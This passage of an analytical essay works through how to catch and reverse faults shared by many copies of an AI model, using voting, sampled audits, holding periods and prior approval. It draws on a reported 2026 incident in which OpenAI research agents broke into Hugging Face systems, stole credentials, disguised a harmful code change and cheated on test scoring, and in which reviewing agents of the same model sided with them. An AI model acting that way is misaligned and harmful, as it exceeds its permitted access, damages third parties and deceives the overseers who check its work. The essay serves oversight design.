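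The best answer to this objection is a second record that the suspected agents don't control. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used, then matched them with logs from its own servers. To deceive both companies, the agents would have had to make consistent changes to records in several places. PeerReview's signed digests serve the same purpose.

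A second record covers only what an agent does to others. Hugging Face could see which of its machines the agents had reached, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning. The evidence of what the agents did is therefore stronger than the evidence of why.

### A judge that took part

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

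METR found that these agents often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

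Hugging Face used an open model from a different company, GLM-5.2, to decode much of the material. This avoided relying on a model under suspicion to interpret the evidence, though models from different companies also share many errors. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and that the same account appeared in its records. These matches connected the two investigations without requiring a model's judgement or an interpretation of an agent's reasoning.

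Other questions need judgement, and rerunning the model helps to answer them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says investigators need, including access to all the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. METR couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Containing a dangerous model can therefore prevent investigators from rerunning it. A sealed copy that only approved investigators can run would reduce this conflict.

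### How many errors precede the first catch

Even a good judge usually checks only a sample of outputs. Suppose a fault shared by all copies of a model produces a bad output on one request in 10,000. The judge checks 1 percent of requests and recognises a bad output 90 percent of the time. The chance of catching a bad output on any one request is 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.9, or nine in ten million. On average, the judge catches the first bad output after about 1.1 million requests, and by then the service has produced about 111 of them.

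If auditors check a fraction *a* of requests and recognise a bad output with probability *c*, a faulty component produces an average of 1/(*ac*) bad outputs up to and including the first one caught. This number doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs, so a rarer fault takes longer to find but produces the same average number of bad outputs by then.

| Requests audited | Bad outputs recognised | Bad outputs by the first catch | Requests by the first catch |
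|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 111 | 1.1 million |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 11 | 111,000 |
| All | 90 percent | 1.1 | 11,000 |
| Any share | None | No catch | No catch |

In the second and last rows, the auditor shares some or all of the model's blind spots. Adding copies and taking a vote changes nothing in any row.

These figures are averages. In the first row, the first catch comes by the 77th bad output in half of all cases, but in one case out of 20 it takes more than 330. Auditors will also have examined about 11,000 outputs by the first catch, and if they wrongly flag one good output in 200, people will have dealt with about 56 false alarms.

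Delay can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose the service handles a million requests a day, auditors are three days behind, and developers need four days to correct the fault. The service produces 700 more bad outputs during those seven days, for a total of about 811. Auditing ten times as many requests reduces the total only to about 711, whereas halving the delay prevents 350 bad outputs. If an update suddenly makes every output bad, the sample includes a bad output within minutes, but seven million go out before the correction. This is why Christiano's limit depends on latency and on the worst harm each decision can cause.

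For a service that sorts customer complaints, 811 errors may be acceptable. If each costs 20 euros to correct, the total is about 16,000 euros. The operator still needs the logs to find the other errors after catching the first, and the errors must not combine into something worse. The same schedule would be reckless for a service that sets drug doses.

Auditors can also choose their sample better. Suppose 1 percent of requests lead to risky actions, the fault occurs only among these, and auditors can recognise them. Checking all of them then takes the same effort as checking a random 1 percent of requests, but the average number of bad outputs by the time auditors catch the first one falls from 111 to 1.1. This advantage disappears if the fault affects requests that looked harmless.

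### Harm that stays done

Hugging Face could repair part of the damage by replacing stolen credentials, but it could not undo the exposure of the four private code repositories. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's machines, so they could probably have destroyed data. The data seems to have survived more because the agents were interested in the test's scoring than because of any safeguard.

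The usual reply is that designers can make harmful actions reversible, but the time allowed for reversal has to be longer than the time it takes to find a fault. Suppose the research group's server keeps every deleted file for 30 days, and the agents handle 10,000 requests a day and wrongly delete one file a day. With the first row's audits, the first catch comes on day 111 on average. The group can then recover the last 30 files, but 81 are gone. If the auditors instead check every deletion within a day, the group will probably recover nearly all the files.

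A holding period can't protect secrets, but earlier detection might have helped in July. OpenAI has since deployed monitoring of written reasoning, which it claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and another alarm would have helped only if somebody had responded to it. OpenAI has therefore also changed its response, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

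### Who answers for a copy

When the members of a blockchain expel a dishonest replica, its owner loses a deposit, and the replacement usually has a different owner. Copies of one AI model have no money of their own, and a new copy behaves like the one it replaces. If OpenAI had removed only the 700 attackers and given the same tasks to 700 new copies under the same conditions, it would probably have seen similar behaviour.

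Replacing a copy helps when the fault is specific to that copy, such as a false document in its memory or a faulty machine. deVadoss and Artzt's supervisor can fix such faults by restarting the model, but not a fault in the model itself, because the new copy has it too.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), an analysis of legal liability, considers whether to count AI agents by model type, by running instance or by shared goals. People and companies have fairly clear boundaries, but developers and agents can easily copy an AI system. The paper concludes that the identity of AI systems remains unresolved. In July, an investigator could have counted 700 attackers, two models, one group with a common aim, or one company.

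By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down work with the research model's family and locked away most of the stored copies, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Acting against the model itself is the best reply to the objection that blame has no effect on a copy. Correcting a model version corrects every copy that runs it, whereas punishing one dishonest employee doesn't reform the others.

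The correction must address the cause, though, and the model was only part of the cause. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and supporting software of one of its public products, the tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1 percent of its original level. The tasks also mattered. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A vote among copies is most likely to fail on tasks like these, which led many copies to look for a way to cheat.

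Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that some agents had been rewarded for cheating on training tasks, and that such cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model. Low-stakes correction depends on retraining to remove errors, but here the automatic scoring had rewarded cheating, so more training with the same scoring could have made the fault worse.

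Even withdrawing the version at fault may leave its effects in place. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left on an OpenAI server and used it to regain administrator access. Retraining or removing only the earlier agents' model would not have blocked this access.

Blame therefore has to fall on whoever controls each of these causes. Developers choose the training and the scoring, and operators choose the tasks, the permissions and the response to alarms. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* notes that a system can hold a faulty node's owner responsible if it ties node identities to real people or organisations. A log of AI agents would need to tie each action to a model version, a configuration and the person or company that started the agent. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, so there was no dispute between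 companies for these records to settle. They would matter more where one company builds a product on another's model.

deVadoss and Artzt warn that liability may grow with the number of redundant modules if they all learned from the same contaminated data. An operator who pays for several models as a safeguard could then owe more when they fail together.

### Combining votes, audits and prior approval

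The designs deal with different kinds of error, so an operator can combine them.

| Design | Errors that copies make independently | Errors that all copies share | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Stops most | Lets them through | Prevents only those that result from independent errors |
| Any copy can object | Stops nearly all, with more false alarms | Lets them through | Prevents only those that result from independent errors |
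| Sampled audits by a different kind of judge | Finds them late | Finds them late, if the judge doesn't share the fault | Comes too late |
| Prior approval by a different kind of judge | Stops those that the judge recognises | Stops those that the judge recognises | Prevents those that the judge recognises |

The choice between the first two rows can matter even when the models are the same. Suppose the research group had asked three copies of the searcher about survey.db, and each had looked in one of the two code folders at random. A majority vote would be no better than a single searcher, because the chance that at least two copies looked in the right folder is also one half. If one objection were enough to stop the deletion, the chance of saving the file would be seven in eight. But the copies would probably have read the planner's vague instruction the same way and all looked in the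 same folder, so neither rule would have helped.

The judge could instead be an ordinary program that searches both folders for the file's name. Its result wouldn't depend on how a model reads an instruction, but it would miss a program that builds the name from separate pieces. The server could let the cleaner move files into the holding area, run this search automatically, and require a person to approve the final deletion. Votes among agents would then be useful mainly for questions the search can't answer, such as whether a file looks like original data.

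OpenAI recommends a similar check for its coding agents. Before any action that needs special permission runs, a second model reviews it and, if it is risky, either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But the attackers hadn't tried to deceive this reviewer, which is also a language model and may share their errors. For the most damaging actions, the approver should be a person or a fixed rule.

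Prior approval takes a lot of work when many actions need it. If a service handles a million requests a day and 1 percent lead to irreversible actions, people must make 10,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, that is full-time work for about 21 people, who may start approving requests without reading them. deVadoss and Artzt also point out that human oversight can't keep up with split-second decisions. For those, a designer can let any one module trigger a safe action, such as slowing a car, though the car will sometimes brake needlessly. Where there is more time, holding areas and delayed payments reduce the number of irreversible actions, so approvers can look closely at the few that remain.
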